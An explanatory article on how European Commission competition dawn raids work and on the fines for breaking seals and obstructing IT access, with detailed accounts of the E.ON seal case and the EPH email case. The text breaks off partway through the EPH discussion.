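# Seals, obstruction fines and data preservation in EU competition dawn raids

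## How a European Commission surprise inspection works

The European Commission, the executive arm of the European Union, enforces the EU's competition rules. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, such as price-fixing cartels between rival companies. Article 102 bans the abuse of a dominant market position. Companies that break these rules seldom volunteer evidence, and they can destroy it if they know an investigation is coming. The Commission may therefore arrive unannounced, search the premises and copy what it finds. The official term for such a visit is "inspection", but lawyers and journalists mostly call it a "dawn raid".

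The European Commission's power to carry out surprise inspections comes from the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 1/2003* (2003), usually shortened to Regulation 1/2003. It took effect on 1 May 2004 and is now up for revision, as the Commission's *Revision of Regulation 1/2003* page documents. Much of the practical detail is in the Commission's *Explanatory note on Commission inspections pursuant to Article 20(4)* (2024), a five-page document that it hands over at the start of every visit. The Commission last revised the note in March 2024, and that version was still on its *Inspections* page in August 2026. The note is the Commission's own reading of its powers rather than law, and the EU courts can correct it.

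### The decision

A compulsory inspection starts with a formal decision, which the Commission adopts without telling the company. Article 20(4) of Regulation 1/2003 requires the decision to specify the inspection's subject matter, purpose and start date, the penalties the company risks, and its right to challenge the decision in court. Before adopting the decision, the Commission must consult the competition authority of the country where the search will take place. EU law does not require the Commission to obtain a judge's warrant to enter business premises.

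According to the European Commission's *Investigative Powers in Practice* (2018), a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, the case law requires the Commission to have reasonable grounds to suspect an infringement and to confine the inspection to the areas where it has such grounds. It need not disclose everything it knows. The General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, has narrowed a few inspection decisions that went too far, including those against Czech Railways and the cable makers Nexans and Prysmian. The Commission says this made no practical difference, because every document already on file also fell within the narrower scope. A company could fairly conclude that a partial victory in court after the search may change very little. Mondaq's *Fishing expedition or legitimate dawn raid* reports that the General Court has since dealt with the need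 for sufficient reasons in a case about the January 2024 inspections of several tyre makers.

The inspectors also carry a written authorisation, which names them and is easy to confuse with the decision. According to CMS's *EU Guidelines*, a law firm's advice to companies, nobody has to submit to a search if the officials bring only an authorisation. This is consistent with the regulation, which allows fines for refusal only when the Commission has ordered the inspection by decision. A company that lets the officials in anyway still has to produce complete records.

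### Arrival and the wait for lawyers

At the door, the inspectors show proof of identity, hand over a certified copy of the decision and ask someone to sign a minute of notification. The signature proves only that the decision was delivered, not that the company agrees to the search. Many companies first learn of the case this way. The European Commission's *Template pursuant to Section 3 (a) of the ICN Framework* (2026), a description of the Commission's procedures written for an international network of competition agencies, lists an inspection among the usual first measures through which a company learns that it is under preliminary investigation. The inspectors may explain procedure and the consequences of refusing, but they do not have to expand on the decision or defend it.

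The company may call its outside lawyers, and most companies do so at once, but it cannot make the inspectors wait for them. Under the European Commission's explanatory note, the inspectors may enter, notify the decision and occupy whichever offices they choose before any lawyer arrives. They will then accept "only a short delay" before they start examining records, copying, sealing or asking questions. The note does not specify the length of this delay. The law firm Clifford Chance tells clients in *How to behave in the event of European Commission or Federal Cartel* (2024) that inspectors will sometimes wait up to 30 minutes, and sometimes not at all.

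Once the work begins, the inspectors have five powers, which the Council of the European Union set out in Article 20(2). They may:

- enter any premises, land and means of transport of the company;
- examine the books and other business records, whatever medium holds them;
- take or obtain copies of those records, or extracts from them, in any form;
- seal business premises, books or records, for as long and as far as the inspection requires;
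- ask any representative or member of staff to explain facts or documents relating to the subject of the inspection, and record the answers.

The Commission copies documents and leaves the originals with the company, because its inspection powers do not include seizure. The company therefore still controls most of its evidence during the search and all of it afterwards. Much of the law on seals, blocked accounts and deleted data follows from this control.

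### When a company resists

The Commission has no police force, and its officials cannot break down the door if a company refuses to open it. They depend on help from the member state where the inspection takes place. Officials of the national competition authority usually accompany them. These national officials must actively assist if either their authority or the Commission asks, and they then have the same five powers as the Commission's inspectors. If the company opposes the inspection, Article 20(6) requires the member state to provide whatever help the inspectors need, including the police where appropriate. The Commission can also ask a national authority to carry out the whole inspection on its behalf, under national law.

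Some countries require a judge's permission before the police may force entry. The Commission may apply for that permission in advance, so that a refusal at the door causes little delay. The judge checks only that the Commission's inspection decision is authentic and that the planned use of force is neither arbitrary nor excessive. To do this, the judge may ask the Commission to explain in detail why it suspects an infringement, how serious the infringement would be, and how the company is involved. But the judge may not question whether the inspection is necessary or demand to see the Commission's file. Only the EU courts can rule on whether the decision is lawful.

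Private homes get more protection. The Commission may search the home of a director or employee only if it reasonably suspects that the home contains business records that could help prove a serious violation, and it must always get a national judge's authorisation first. Inspectors may enter the home and examine and copy business records, but Article 21 does not let them affix seals or demand explanations.

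### Holding the data still

From the moment of notification, the company must act with "particular diligence" and take all appropriate measures to preserve the evidence it has. Under the European Commission's explanatory note, the company is responsible for telling its staff. If an employee who was not warned clears out a mailbox on the first morning, the company risks a fine, because the Commission treats negligent as well as deliberate deletion as possible obstruction. The duty continues after the inspection. For this, the Commission relies on a 2019 General Court judgment in a case brought by the chipmaker Qualcomm, upheld on appeal by the Court of Justice.

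Mere passivity is not enough either. The company has to cooperate "fully and actively", and in practice this falls mostly on its IT department. The inspectors may require staff to explain how the systems fit together and then to carry out specific tasks on them. The note gives these examples:

- switching on a litigation hold, a function built into many email and document systems that keeps an item even after the user has deleted it;
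- temporarily blocking individual user accounts, so that their owners cannot log in and alter or delete anything;
- temporarily disconnecting running computers from the network, which also cuts off anyone trying to reach them from outside;
- removing drives from computers and reinstalling them;
- helping the inspectors with administrator access rights, which open up parts of a system that ordinary users cannot see;
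- running particular commands on the systems to gather information.

While these measures are in place, the company must not interfere with them, and it has to inform the employees they affect.

An obvious weakness of this arrangement is that the people who block the accounts work for the company under suspicion. An inspector watching them may not be able to tell whether a block has taken effect, or whether a colleague has lifted it an hour later. The note partly addresses this by requiring the company, if the inspectors ask, to show them how it carried out their requests. The company can either hand over log files, which are a system's automatic records of actions taken on it, or keep the inspectors informed of the instructions it gave to its employees. Log files are better evidence, because an instruction doesn't show that anyone followed it.

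### The search

The inspectors cannot read everything, so they first pick the people whose data they want, then the servers, laptops, phones and backup media that may hold it, and then a time period and the types of file. They revise these choices during the inspection, using what they find on site and what colleagues find at other companies being inspected at the same time.

The Commission's technicians next make forensic copies, which are exact duplicates of the stored data, and the inspectors search those instead of the originals. The European Commission told the OECD that since 2013 everything copied has gone onto a central review platform that the inspectors set up at the company. The platform indexes the whole data set, so a keyword search returns results at once. An inspector then opens each hit and judges whether it matters to the case. The forensic software, which the Commission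 began using in 2006, can also restore deleted files unless they have been overwritten.

The search covers cloud services as well as machines on the premises, and the Commission claims access to anything the company itself can access, wherever the server is. It also covers employees' own phones and laptops if they use them for work and the inspectors find them on the premises. An employee who insists that a phone is purely private may still have to let an inspector check that it holds no business records. The search also covers paper, and in 2018 the Commission was still finding incriminating handwritten notes and notebooks.

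Company staff and lawyers may follow the inspectors and watch them review documents, a practice known as shadowing. They may not get in the way, and the Commission will not tell them its search terms. It argues that the terms are only a preliminary step and that the company will eventually see every document selected. The Commission concedes that some national authorities discuss their keywords, but those authorities then put every hit on file, relevant or not.

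Shadowing is most useful for protecting legal professional privilege, which keeps certain communications between a company and its lawyers confidential. A lawyer who spots a privileged email on the screen can object immediately. If the company justifies its claim well enough, the inspectors may agree to leave out a whole folder. They may also agree to tag doubtful documents so that the inspection team leader can go through them separately with a company representative.

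Inspectors can also question staff. The company gets a copy of any recording. If an employee was not authorised to speak for the company, it can correct or add to the answers by a deadline the Commission sets. Companies have limited protection against self-incrimination. According to the regulation's preamble, a company complying with a Commission decision cannot be forced to admit an infringement, but it must answer factual questions and provide documents even when these help to prove one.

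### Seals overnight

An inspection typically takes less than a working week, but that includes several nights when the inspectors are away and the company's staff, guards and cleaners still have access to the building. Before leaving in the evening, the inspectors can seal the room they have been working in, or any cabinet or office they have not finished with. The seal is a sticker, pictured on the European Commission's website, that is visibly damaged if anyone opens the door. It does not keep the door shut, but it lets the inspectors see the next morning whether someone has opened it.

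To make the seal usable as evidence, the inspectors write a minute when they affix it and another when they remove it, recording its condition at that time. In between, the company must ensure that nobody breaks the seal, deliberately or carelessly. The Council of the European Union indicated in the preamble that seals should normally stay on for no more than 72 hours. The operative article does not include this figure and requires only that the sealing be necessary for the inspection.

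### The signed list and the departure

Towards the end, the inspectors show the company the documents they have provisionally selected. The company can then claim privilege, point out sensitive personal data such as health records, or argue that a document is unrelated to the subject of the inspection. The Commission hears the company's arguments but decides for itself what is relevant. The selection tends to be a little larger than the inspectors want, because they may collect items whole. If one attachment to an email interests them, they can take the email and all its other attachments.

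The Commission then asks the company to sign the final export list, an inventory of every item selected. The company receives a data carrier, such as a USB stick, containing all of those items, and the inspectors leave with two identical copies on encrypted carriers. A sample list that the Commission publishes for companies also contains a hash value, a short string of characters computed from the data. Even a slight change to the data changes the string, so either side can later check that its copy has not been altered.

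Before leaving, the inspectors wipe the company's data from their own equipment so that no known technique could recover it. They return hardware borrowed from the company without wiping it. If they have not finished selecting documents, they can take the remaining data to Brussels in a sealed envelope and complete the search there. This is called a continued inspection.

When the inspectors leave, the Commission has not yet decided whether the company broke competition rules. It may drop the case or open formal proceedings, and in the meantime the company can ask about the status of the case. The company can challenge the inspection decision before the General Court immediately, but doing so does not suspend the inspection. It generally cannot challenge the inspectors' conduct during the visit until it appeals the final decision in the case, which may come years later. If the Commission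 never issues a final decision, the company can sue it for damages.

### The fines

Three ceilings apply, and all of them depend on the company's turnover in the preceding business year.

Article 23(1) allows the Commission to fine a company up to 1% of its total turnover for intentional or negligent misconduct during an inspection. The article covers producing incomplete records, refusing to submit to the inspection, giving incorrect or misleading answers (or failing to correct them in time), and broken seals. It does not separately list deleting messages or leaving open an account that should be blocked. The Commission calls such conduct obstruction, a term not found in the article, and must treat it as one of the listed violations, such as refusing to submit.

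Article 24 is instead meant to end a company's continuing refusal. The Commission may impose periodic penalty payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of refusal, counted from a date it sets. Once the company has complied, the Commission may set a lower total.

The third ceiling, in Article 23(2), limits the fine for the cartel or abuse itself to 10% of total turnover.

For a company with a yearly turnover of €3.65 billion, or €10 million a day, the maximum fine would be €36.5 million for obstruction and €365 million for the infringement. Daily penalties could be up to €500,000, so they would take 73 days to reach the maximum fine for obstruction. When setting a fine, the Commission must consider the gravity and duration of the infringement. Before imposing it, the Commission must hear the company and consult a committee of national competition authorities. It has three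 years to act on misconduct in an inspection. Each new investigative step restarts this period, up to a total of six years, not counting time spent in court. The EU courts can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

All these penalties fall on companies, not individuals. A manager who tears a seal or an employee who deletes a chat pays nothing to the Commission, and any consequences for them are up to their employer or national law. The Council of the European Union specified that the fines are not criminal. Some member states punish individuals for competition offences, and the regulation allows this but restricts the use of evidence from the Commission. National authorities may use evidence from another authority to imprison someone only if the sending authority's law provides for similar sanctions. The Commission has no sanctions for individuals, so on that wording, evidence it copies in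 a raid and passes on cannot be used to imprison a manager for a cartel.

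## Broken seals: the E.ON and Suez Environnement cases

In January 2008, the Commission fined E.ON Energie AG (E.ON), the Munich subsidiary of the German energy group of the same name, €38 million for breaking a seal. It was the Commission's first fine for this offence. E.ON challenged the fine in both EU courts and lost its final appeal in November 2012, six and a half years after the inspection. The judges had to decide how much a damaged seal sticker proves. The last judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *E.ON Energie AG v European Commission* (2012), describes the seal, the room and the keys in some detail.

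### The sealed room in Munich

The European Commission suspected anti-competitive practices on the German energy markets, according to *Antitrust* (2008), its press release announcing the fine. It adopted its inspection decision on 24 May 2006. Five days later, four of its officials and six from the Bundeskartellamt, the German competition authority, arrived at E.ON's offices, and E.ON did not object.

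The visit began at three in the afternoon, according to *Breaching the seal*, a note by the law firm Fieldfisher. That left the inspectors only a few hours. They selected documents for closer examination and put them in room G.505, which E.ON had made available. By the end of the day they had not copied or fully catalogued these documents.

The team leader locked the door, took the key and stuck a seal across the gap between the door and its frame, with about two thirds of the seal on the door. Representatives of the Commission, the Bundeskartellamt and E.ON then signed a record of the sealing. E.ON's representative had been told what the seal meant and what could happen if it was broken, and the seal carried a printed warning about fines.

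The seal was a blue plastic label measuring 9 by 6 centimetres, with the yellow stars of the European flag. The plastic is so strong that it hardly ever tears. The white adhesive on the back makes tampering visible. When someone peels off the label, some adhesive stays on the door, spelling "VOID" repeatedly across the whole area in letters about 5 millimetres high. The label turns transparent in the same places, so the word appears there too, and it remains visible even if someone presses the label back onto the door.

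In answers reprinted by EUbusiness, the Commission described two more signs of tampering. A label is very difficult to put back in exactly its old position, so traces of glue tend to show beside it. Glue also ends up on parts of the label's back where there was none before.

The inspectors returned at about 8:45 the next morning and reported all of these signs. "VOID" was clearly visible over the entire label, which had shifted about 2 millimetres upwards and sideways, exposing adhesive at its lower and right-hand edges. The label had not torn and still stretched from the frame to the door. When the team leader opened the door half an hour later, the inspectors saw white traces on the back of the label, next to the transparent letters, where there should have been none.

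The Commission and the Bundeskartellamt signed a report of the breach, but E.ON refused to sign. On 31 May it put its own statement on the record. E.ON wrote that nobody had noticed any change in the documents when the door was opened, and that the "VOID" lettering left on the door frame was completely intact. It also noted that someone who had watched the sealing had found it unusually slow.

The inspectors had not documented the scene well. Nobody photographed the seal before the team leader opened the door, and opening it pulled the label off the door panel. The only photographs were taken that afternoon with a mobile phone.

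E.ON first argued that the Commission had held the only key to the room. In reply to a formal request for information, it later disclosed that 20 other master keys were in circulation. The lock had therefore kept out only people without a master key, and the Commission had relied on an adhesive seal against everyone else. In January 2008, two weeks before the Commission's decision, E.ON submitted affidavits from 20 people who it said had held those keys. All of them declared that between 7 p.m. and 9.30 the next morning they had either not been in the building or not opened the door.

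### E.ON's explanations and the evidence on each

After the seal was broken, the Commission took 20 months to reach a decision, mostly because E.ON kept offering new explanations. It questioned the seal's manufacturer, 3M, as well as the cleaning company and E.ON's security service, and had all ten inspectors fill in questionnaires. It also hired an independent adhesives expert, whom the judgment calls only Mr Kr. E.ON commissioned three opinions from a scientific institute, and Mr Kr. responded to them in a second report.

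In The Irish Times' *Eon could get €500m fine for seal tampering*, an E.ON spokesman said that slamming doors in nearby rooms had shaken the seal loose. E.ON later attributed the vibration to the conference room next door, according to Crowell & Moring's *Fine of € 38 million (US$ 51 million) for Procedural Breach*. The Commission accepted that vibration could loosen a seal by a millimetre or two along the gap between door and frame, but this would not make "VOID" appear over the whole surface or leave glue at the edges and on the back. E.ON's institute had tested how the label responded to shearing, peeling and compression. The General Court, which heard the case first, found no proof that any shaking that night had altered the seal.

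E.ON first suggested that a cleaner had moved the seal while wiping the door. It then argued that the cleaning product, Synto, had affected the adhesive. Its institute tested how the label peeled after contact with Synto. The Commission got the same detergent from the cleaning company and ran its own tests. The General Court found the institute's work unconvincing because the samples were small and the amount of cleaning agent was questionable. E.ON had also refused to use original seals or to let a Commission official watch the tests.

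The General Court added that E.ON should have told the cleaning company what the seal was and made sure that its employee did not break it. If better tests had proved that an unwarned cleaner damaged the seal, they would therefore also have been strong evidence of E.ON's own negligence.

E.ON also blamed the humidity in Munich that night. Its institute's third opinion covered humidity together with ageing and Synto. The General Court held that E.ON had not shown that humidity changed the seal, alone or combined with vibration. The Commission concluded more broadly that all the suggested factors together could not have produced what the inspectors found.

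E.ON's most forceful argument concerned the seal's age, which came up in four of its six grounds of appeal. 3M had manufactured the label in December 2002, nearly three and a half years before the inspection, and E.ON said it was past its shelf life. The Commission replied that the seals had no expiry date. The product guarantee might have run out, but many seals from the same batch had since worked properly in tests.

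The General Court relied on the fact that the inspectors had used other seals from the same batch in the building, and none of them showed "VOID". E.ON objected that a manufacturing defect may affect only single items, and that the other seals were on three filing cabinets rather than a soundproofed door with an aluminium frame. This objection is logically fair, because three working seals do not prove that a fourth was free of defects. But E.ON never showed that an old label produces "VOID" markings by itself, and the Court of Justice agreed that E.ON needed to show this causal link. The Court of Justice also noted that E.ON had not disputed a finding that the seals suited practically any surface.

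E.ON also suggested that the inspectors had not cleaned the door properly, or that the aluminium was unsuitable. But according to 3M's technical information, a label on a dirty or unsuitable surface sticks badly, and the "VOID" markings may then fail to appear when someone lifts it. Poor adhesion could therefore hide a breach, but it would not create false signs of one.

The Commission had explained that lifting and replacing a label damages the letters left behind. E.ON argued that, because the letters on the door frame were intact, nobody had replaced the label there, and the "VOID" markings on that part must be a false alarm. The markings on the door could then be a false alarm too. The General Court called this irrelevant because the evidence as a whole showed that someone had removed the seal from the door. The Court of Justice would not reopen a question of fact. The General Court also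 saw no need to decide whether such seals can give false alarms, because E.ON had not proved anything that undermined the Commission's evidence.

The courts left one technical question open, but the shifted label and misplaced glue still seem to be the best evidence against E.ON, because none of its explanations accounts for them well. This evidence rests largely on what the inspectors recorded and remembered, although eight of them confirmed that the seal had changed.

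### Who had to prove what

E.ON's main legal complaint was that the courts had reversed the burden of proof. The parties agreed that the Commission must prove an infringement, that companies are presumed innocent, and that any remaining doubt counts in their favour. They disagreed about what happens once the Commission has presented its evidence.

Under EU case law, whether a company must prove its alternative explanation depends on the Commission's evidence. If the Commission has only circumstantial facts, such as rivals' prices moving together, and argues that only collusion can explain them, the company can defeat the case by offering another plausible explanation. But if the Commission has direct evidence, for instance that the company attended a cartel meeting, the company must prove its explanation.

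E.ON said that a "VOID" marking was ambiguous and belonged with the circumstantial evidence. The courts put it with the direct evidence, because the Commission had a signed report of the breach and the inspectors' statements as well as the label. E.ON therefore had to prove two things about each of its explanations:

- that the circumstance had really existed, for example that the seal was too old;
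- that it cast doubt on the Commission's evidence, for example because an old seal shows "VOID" without anyone lifting it.

A company is excused from this burden only if the Commission's own conduct has made the proof impossible. E.ON invoked this exception, citing the old label and the lack of photographs from before the door was opened. The General Court found that neither had created a real uncertainty, and the Court of Justice treated this as a finding of fact.

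The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice confirms that E.ON Energie AG must pay* (2012) also gives a practical reason for the Court's approach. If a company could discredit a seal merely by saying that it might have been defective, the Commission could no longer use seals at all. This is hard to dispute, but the rule puts a company in a difficult position because the Commission chooses, buys and applies the seals. E.ON had to disprove the reliability of a product that it had never used before.

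The rule was also partly new. Yves Bot was the advocate general in this case, the member of the Court of Justice who gives an independent opinion before the judges decide. Bot (2012), in *Opinion of Advocate General Bot delivered on 21 June 2012*, observed that the General Court had gone further than the earlier judgments it cited, but he saw nothing wrong with the result on this point.

### Why negligence was enough

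The Commission can fine a company for breaking a seal either intentionally or negligently. It found that E.ON had broken the seal and had acted "at least negligently", but did not decide whether the breach was intentional.

The case for negligence was fairly simple. E.ON was a large company with its own security service, and it knew about the seal but had not told everyone in the building to leave it alone. E.ON also said that no unauthorised person had been inside that night. It may have meant this to show that there was no intruder, but it also meant that E.ON could not blame an outsider. E.ON argued that it should not be held responsible for people other than its staff, such as the cleaner. The General Court replied that everyone in the building was there with E.ON's authorisation.

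The General Court said that E.ON had to take "all necessary measures to prevent any tampering with the seal", in a statement quoted by Out-Law News. Lawyers noticed how demanding this is. Fieldfisher asks whether a company would still be negligent if an employee who had taken part in a cartel broke a seal to remove the evidence, against clear instructions. The firm thinks only a camera or a permanent guard at the door would reliably deal with this risk. Jones Day's *Antitrust Alert* (2011) suggests putting up airport-style cordons if necessary.

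The courts did not answer Fieldfisher's question, and did not need to, because E.ON had not even warned everyone. In principle, a company that did everything reasonable could still argue that it was not negligent, but it is unclear how much it would have to do.

### Why nobody had to show that the door was opened

The Commission did not claim to know that anyone had entered room G.505 or that a document was missing. E.ON considered this decisive because, in its view, a seal exists to protect documents, so there was no harm if nobody opened the door.

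The Court of Justice saw the harm as the doubt that a broken seal creates. Once inspectors find one, they can no longer be sure that the evidence behind it is complete, whether or not anybody went in. The rule is meant to prevent that doubt.

In this case the doubt also could not be resolved, because the inspectors had no complete list of what they had put in the room and so could not check whether anything was missing. For the same reason, E.ON's statement that the documents looked unchanged did not help much.

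The Commission argued in EUbusiness that if inspectors had to prove who broke a seal or what that person took, they would have to guard the door all night, which would make the seal unnecessary. It admitted that it could almost never prove that someone had broken a seal intentionally or removed documents.

The Commission can therefore fine a company whether a cleaner dislodged the seal or a manager broke it to take a folder. One might expect this difference to affect at least the size of the fine.

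### How the Commission arrived at €38 million

The fine was about 0.14% of E.ON's annual turnover, or roughly one seventh of the 1% maximum. Jones Day quotes the Commission's reasons from the decision.

In setting the fine, the Commission considered the seriousness of the breach, which it linked to the uncatalogued documents. It also considered deterrence, reasoning that a company must not benefit from breaking a seal and that the fine therefore has to reflect the company's size. The Commission also took into account that it was applying the provision for the first time. In earlier cases of obstruction, such as hiding documents or delaying the inspectors, it had instead increased the fine for the cartel or abuse itself.

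The Commission said it would have considered a higher fine if E.ON's case had not been the first of its kind. It still imposed more than a symbolic fine, saying that novelty could not be allowed to undermine deterrence and that E.ON had plenty of competition lawyers, both in-house and outside. The General Court agreed, noting that the provision was more than three years old and that inspectors had already put seals on the premises of other companies in the group.

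The decision gave reasons for a large fine but no calculation, so E.ON could not work out why the amount was €38 million rather than €20 million or €60 million. The General Court held that, because the Commission had published no guidelines for fines of this kind, it did not have to state a basic amount or put figures on aggravating and mitigating factors.

The General Court also rejected all of E.ON's arguments in mitigation. Negligence was not a mitigating factor because the regulation expressly covers it, and neither was the lack of proof that documents had been lost. E.ON had obtained expert opinions and questioned its keyholders, but the court regarded this as E.ON defending itself rather than helping the investigation.

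### The argument over proportionality

On appeal, E.ON argued that the fine was disproportionate because the Commission had no evidence that the door was opened or that documents were missing, and had contributed to the confusion by using an old seal. E.ON said that the General Court should have used its power to reduce the fine.

Bot agreed with E.ON that the General Court had erred, though for his own reasons. He thought the court had failed to form an independent view of the fine, since on four of the six points in its assessment it had expressly referred back to what the Commission had said. He considered this serious because the Commission investigates, prosecutes and decides competition cases. Such a system is compatible with the right to a fair trial only if a court then examines the whole case afresh.

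Bot objected that the General Court had justified the fine by E.ON's size without ever stating its turnover, which he thought a court reviewing a turnover-based fine should have known. A fine of €38 million at 0.14% implies a turnover of about €27.1 billion. But E.ON's annual report for 2005 showed €23.2 billion, and at the hearing E.ON put that year's figure at €25 billion. On those figures the fine comes to 0.16% or 0.15% of turnover, so the difference would not have changed much.

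His other example was negligence, which the Commission treats as a mitigating circumstance under its own guidelines when it fines cartels. The General Court had reasoned that negligence could not reduce E.ON's fine because negligent breaches are also punishable under the regulation. Bot replied that this only showed that a negligent breach is an infringement, and did not settle whether it deserves as large a fine as a deliberate one. He proposed sending the case back for the General Court to reassess the fine.

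The Commission was dissatisfied with this opinion and asked for a new hearing five days later. The Court of Justice refused the request but decided the case in the Commission's favour.

The Court of Justice does not set fines itself when it hears an appeal. It intervenes only if a fine is "excessive to the point of being disproportionate", and it found that E.ON's was not. It held that breaking a seal is serious by its nature, even if the door stayed shut. E.ON had never contested that the fine was 0.14% of its turnover, so the court took that figure as established. The seal's age could not reduce the fine, because the General Court had found that it made no difference to how the seal worked. The Court of Justice did not discuss Bot's point about negligence, which seems to merit an answer.

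To assess deterrence, the Court of Justice compared the fine with what E.ON might have gained. For a proven infringement of the competition rules, E.ON risked a fine of up to 10% of its turnover, an amount Bot put at €2.7 billion. A company that removes the evidence from a sealed room might escape that fine altogether. The court therefore did not find €38 million excessive. The same comparison would also support the argument that €38 million is too low.

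### Suez Environnement admits a breach

When the General Court ruled on E.ON in December 2010, the Commission was already pursuing a case over another broken seal. It had inspected several French water companies from 13 to 16 April 2010, including Lyonnaise des Eaux, a subsidiary of the water and waste group Suez Environnement. The inspectors sealed an office door at its headquarters and found the seal broken on the morning of the second day.

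The Commission opened formal proceedings in June. Suez Environnement called the breach "unfortunate", Agence Europe (2010) reported. The two companies admitted that an employee of Lyonnaise des Eaux had broken the seal, but said it was unintentional. On 24 May 2011 the Commission fined them €8 million. The European Commission's press release on the decision, *Antitrust* (2011), gives the familiar reason that a broken seal makes inspections less effective.

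Because of the admission, the Commission did not need adhesive experts or tests with cleaning products, and it finished in 13 months instead of the 20 it had taken with E.ON. It also reduced the fine because the companies had cooperated. Agence Europe's *Suez Environment and LDE are fined for breach of a seal* (2011) reports that they had done so immediately and constructively and had provided more information than they had to. E.ON, which had submitted three expert opinions and 20 affidavits, had received no reduction for cooperation.

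The gap between E.ON's €38 million fine and Suez Environnement's €8 million fine does not show how much cooperation mattered, because the companies differed in size and the Commission had no published method that would isolate its effect. Suez Environnement's claim that the breach was unintentional could not have spared it a fine, because negligence is enough. Still, a company that finds a broken seal has a clear incentive to find out quickly who broke it and tell the Commission. E.ON's strategy led to years of litigation and no reduction in its fine.

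### What a broken seal can prove

A "VOID" marking is evidence only that the label came away from the surface underneath. In E.ON's case, the Commission could place this within a period of less than 14 hours overnight, but could not tell from the marking who was responsible. At least 20 people had keys, and the label would have looked the same whichever of them had lifted it, or if a cleaner had lifted it without opening the door.

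The rest of the case against E.ON depended on the legal rules on negligence and proof. Without those rules, even a seal with reliable adhesive would be of little use for punishing anyone.

An intact seal does not prove that nobody entered the room. 3M recommended additional security measures where tampering could have severe consequences, such as a significant financial loss. The General Court read this as referring to false negatives, meaning seals that fail to show "VOID" after someone has lifted them. If the label does not stick well, a careful person might be able to remove it and put it back. An unmarked label is therefore weaker evidence that nobody entered than a marked label is that somebody interfered. A seal also covers only the door it is on, so it would not have protected room G.505 if there had been another way in.

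Some of the uncertainty in Munich was avoidable. A complete list of the documents would have shown whether any were missing, although inspectors often seal a room because they have not had time to make one. It would have been easier to ask about spare keys on the first evening and to photograph the label at 8:45 the next morning, before anyone opened the door.

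## Email accounts left open and redirected: the EPH case

On 28 March 2012 the Commission fined Energetický a průmyslový holding (EPH), a Czech energy company, and its subsidiary EP Investment Advisors €2.5 million for obstructing an inspection in Prague. Citron (2012), in *Crackdown on IT Obstruction of Dawn Raids*, noted that this was the first fine for obstructing a search of IT systems. The Commission's earlier obstruction fines had concerned broken seals.

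The case was about access to email and its diversion, though people often remember it as one about deleted emails. One man got back into an email account that the inspectors had blocked, and another arranged for his incoming mail to be kept out of his inbox. Nobody proved that either of them deleted anything. The inspection ended on 26 November 2009, and the companies lost their appeal on 26 November 2014. The judgment (General Court, 2014) describes the three-day inspection almost hour by hour.

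### Day one: four new passwords

At 9:30 on Tuesday 24 November 2009, seven Commission representatives and four from the Czech competition authority began their inspection on the fifth floor of an office building in Prague. The day before, the website Euro.cz had reported that inspections might be coming and had interviewed EPH's spokesman, an outside public relations expert. That evening he emailed a link to the article to several of the companies' senior people.

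The inspectors notified their decision to the executive director of EP Investment Advisors, who also sat on EPH's board. The companies said they had no objection. An inspector then told him that the IT department had to block four email accounts belonging to people in key positions, including his own and the spokesman's. Each account would get a new password known only to the inspectors, so that only they could log in.

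EPH had no IT department. Its former parent, J&T Finance Group, had sold it weeks earlier, and a bank in that group was still providing IT services to the two companies until they moved to new premises. The eight IT employees all worked in one room on the third floor. Every email to the two companies went through a J&T Finance Group server before it reached an individual account, which mattered on the second day.

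At about 11:30 the Commission's IT inspector asked the head of the IT department to block the four accounts until further notice. The inspectors later recorded in their minutes, which the head of IT signed, that they had made clear to him that the account holders were to stay locked out for the whole inspection, or until the inspectors allowed new passwords. At about 12:30 one of his employees changed the passwords while he and the inspector watched.

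At around 14:00 the spokesman, who was working from home, phoned the IT department because he could not get into his email. A different employee took the call and reset his password. The account's log file showed continuous access from 14:50 until 13:05 the next day.

### Days two and three: the missing mail

On the second day the IT inspector tried to open the spokesman's account and found that his password no longer worked. He asked for another reset, so that the account would be blocked again and he could examine it.

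At about noon that day, the executive director asked the head of IT to stop new emails from reaching the inboxes of the four blocked accounts. The head of IT passed the instruction on, and the messages stayed on the J&T Finance Group server. Neither told the inspectors.

This was harder to notice than a changed password, because the inspectors could still log in to the executive director's account and read everything in it. They noticed only at noon on the third day that nothing new had arrived. The head of IT then explained what he had done.

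It later turned out that his department had diverted only the executive director's mail, although the request had covered all four accounts. Some descriptions of the case don't reflect this. The Commission's announcement of the fine, reproduced in CLMR's *European Commission fines Czech energy companies Energetický a průmyslový holding*, refers to "certain blocked accounts", and Citron's summary also uses the plural.

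The two failures overlapped by about an hour on the second day. The inspectors therefore had sole control of all four accounts for only about 90 minutes of the almost 48 hours between the first password change and noon on the third day.

### One negligent act and one intentional act

The Commission opened formal proceedings in May 2010. It originally also suspected the companies of failing to open encrypted emails, an allegation Hall (2010) lists alongside the other two in *European Commission Fines*. According to Jones Day, the Commission held that its right of access to business documents also entitles inspectors to the passwords that protect them. The formal charges of December 2010 still included this allegation, but the Commission's final finding covers only the open account and the diverted mail.

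The regulation has no separate offence of obstruction, so the Commission classified both incidents as a refusal to submit to an inspection, even though the companies had let the inspectors in without objecting. The companies argued that the Commission had to prove that their records were incomplete, but the General Court held that, for the spokesman's account, it was enough that the inspectors had asked for exclusive access and had not received it. A company can therefore be found to have refused an inspection hours after letting the inspectors in.

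The Commission found the companies negligent in reopening the spokesman's account because the head of IT had failed to brief his staff. The inspectors had given him detailed instructions, and he should have promptly passed them on and made sure that his staff complied. The knowledge of the employee who reset the password was therefore irrelevant, as was the spokesman's alleged ignorance of the inspection.

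The Commission found the diversion intentional. Both the executive director and the head of IT knew that the inspectors were to have exclusive access to the four accounts, and nobody had made an exception for incoming mail. The General Court agreed, adding that the companies had offered no plausible alternative explanation. It did not look into why the executive director wanted his mail diverted; it was enough that both men knew the instruction and acted against it.

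### Were the instructions good enough?

The companies argued that both incidents happened because the inspectors had not properly explained the obligations or the penalties. The General Court replied that the inspectors had given the executive director the explanatory note and the inspection decision, which mentioned the duty to cooperate and the possible fines. The inspectors did not have to repeat this to each person. The duty to cooperate binds the company from notification, whether or not a particular employee has heard about it. Inspectors have limited time and must be able to assume that the company will pass on their instructions.

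The companies also said the executive director had understood that he was not to tell anyone about the inspection. The court considered this irrelevant, partly because he had himself sent the inspectors to the head of IT to have the accounts blocked. The companies further claimed that he had told the inspectors he would stop his incoming mail, but the court found no evidence of this.

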